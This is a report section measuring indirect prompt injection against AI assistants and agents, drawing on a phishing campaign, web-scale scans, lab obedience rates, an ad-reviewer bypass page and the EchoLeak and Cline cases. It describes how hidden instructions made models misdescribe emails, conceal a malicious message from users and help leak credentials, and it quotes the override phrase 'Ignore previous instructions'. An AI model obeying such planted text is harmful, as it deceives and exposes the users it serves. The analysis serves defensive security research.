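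In October 2026, the security firm Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both email recipients and their AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the email carried a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open, along with hidden instructions that could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. The attacker only had to guess that the assistant would summarise the inbox, a safe guess for an office worker. The instructions did not need to name a tool or private file, because the recipient would do the harmful part by opening the attachment. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no confirmed victims.

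### Planted instructions on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count. Google published a similar scan in April 2026. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had published *Fooling AI Agents* a month earlier.

| Source | Sample | Method | Found | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
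| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive, plus 3,346 results from two internet-scanning services | 3,963 search phrases, then checks by hand | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | Models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 laboratory runs |
| Google | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages | Search phrases, an AI classifier, then checks by hand | No total, but a 32% rise in malicious cases over three months | None reported |
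| Unit 42 | The firm's own monitoring data | Detection by the firm's systems | 12 described cases and percentages, but no total | No confirmed success against a deployed ad checker |

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages in the archive, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages belonged to only 285 of the archive's 24.8 million hosts. They found the other injections by searching the scanning services for the same phrases, so those can't be used to calculate a rate.

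Khodayari and colleagues classified only 13 of these injected instructions as attempts to extract secrets. They classified 8,894 as attempts to disrupt an AI system's output, for example by asking for random numbers. They also found 4,093 attempts to stop AI systems from reusing the site's content and 3,096 attempts to expose bots, with some injections counted under more than one aim. Site operators' own content contained 80% of the injections, and comments and other user contributions contained 1.4%.

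The researchers tested 100 different injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page presented in four formats. Small open models followed the injected instructions in 4.2% of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% when software had reduced the page to plain text and 0.2% when the model received the full response from the web server. The 0.2% figure is partly misleading because about a quarter of those runs failed with errors, mainly when the page was too long for the model. None of these figures measures the rate of harm, because the models always read the page and many of the injected instructions were silly.

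The 32% rise that Google reported covers November 2025 to February 2026. Without a starting number, the rise could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Google also found no significant use of the data-theft payloads that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

Unit 42 describes a scam page as the first real-world "bypass" of an AI system that reviews advertisements, although it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed system. The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden and worded in different ways, so that at least one might get past whatever filter the reviewer used. As with EchoLeak's long email, the attacker put many guesses in a single payload to make up for uncertainty about the target.

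Web scans can't count the tools that criminals share privately. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack agents through indirect prompt injection. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't establish how many attacks have used the tools or how many worked.

### Generic and tailored payloads

Injections on the web are typically much cruder than the payloads researchers use in tests. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates account for 95% of injections, and 99% of injections are simply instructions to the model to drop its task and do something else. Researchers who write tailored payloads for tests often know the user's request when they write them.

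The payloads in the Copilot, EchoLeak and Cline cases fall between these extremes. The attackers fitted them to one product's filters, tools or usual tasks, and relied on the model or the victim to supply the rest. The closest laboratory equivalent is Hofer and colleagues' task-universal setting. None of these attackers had to discover a private request, because they wrote the request themselves, chose an agent with a fixed task, or covered many likely requests at once.

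Prompt injections found on the web seem crude partly because of how researchers search for them. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security firm Forcepoint looked for patterns such as "Ignore previous instructions". Google also started from a list of known phrases, as did Khodayari and colleagues. Such a search would probably have missed EchoLeak's email, which read like advice to an employee and never mentioned AI. The false statements about prices and policies in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark would be even harder to find. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

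### Missing successes and missing failures

Nobody outside the affected companies has a good count of attempted or successful attacks on agents in use, so the true success rate is unknown.

Successful attacks can leave few traces. EchoLeak's payload contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so an employee would have had little reason to suspect it. In the Cline case, the intruder closed the hostile issue within about five minutes and changed its title to "user error". The issue later disappeared from GitHub, and Bargury recovered it from an independent archive. The theft became obvious to users only when someone published an altered program with the stolen credential. An intruder who wanted to stay hidden could have kept or sold the credential instead.

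There could be many unknown incidents even if few are known. If each successful attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 300 successful attacks became public. The real chance of publicity is unknown and probably varies widely. For example, a company is more likely to notice altered software that thousands of people download than one private document sent to a stranger.

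Past incidents also depended on what the agents in use at the time could do. If few agents could spend money or run commands, few attacks could do serious damage, however vulnerable the models were. Google expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper.

Failed attacks are missing from the record too. Researchers choose a promising product, try ideas until one works, and publish it. A team that fails usually has nothing to publish. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted successful demonstrations by four research teams in ten days of July 2026. That shows how often skilled people find a flaw worth publishing, but not how often an ordinary attack works. Many of these reports also come from firms that sell protection against the attacks, while the makers of the affected products have a commercial reason to play the attacks down.

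A demonstration proves that a specific attack was possible on one version of a product. Turning that result into a rate would require knowing how many customers had the vulnerable set-up, how often their agents read outside text, how many attackers tried, and how long the flaw stayed open. Microsoft could estimate some of these figures for EchoLeak from its own logs, but Aim Labs could not.

Some website owners can already collect part of the missing data. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections that work as honeypots, which ask a visiting agent to contact a particular address or otherwise reveal itself. The owner can count the agents that obey. To calculate what share obey, the owner would also have to identify the agents that read the instruction and ignored it, which is difficult when their visits look like anyone else's.
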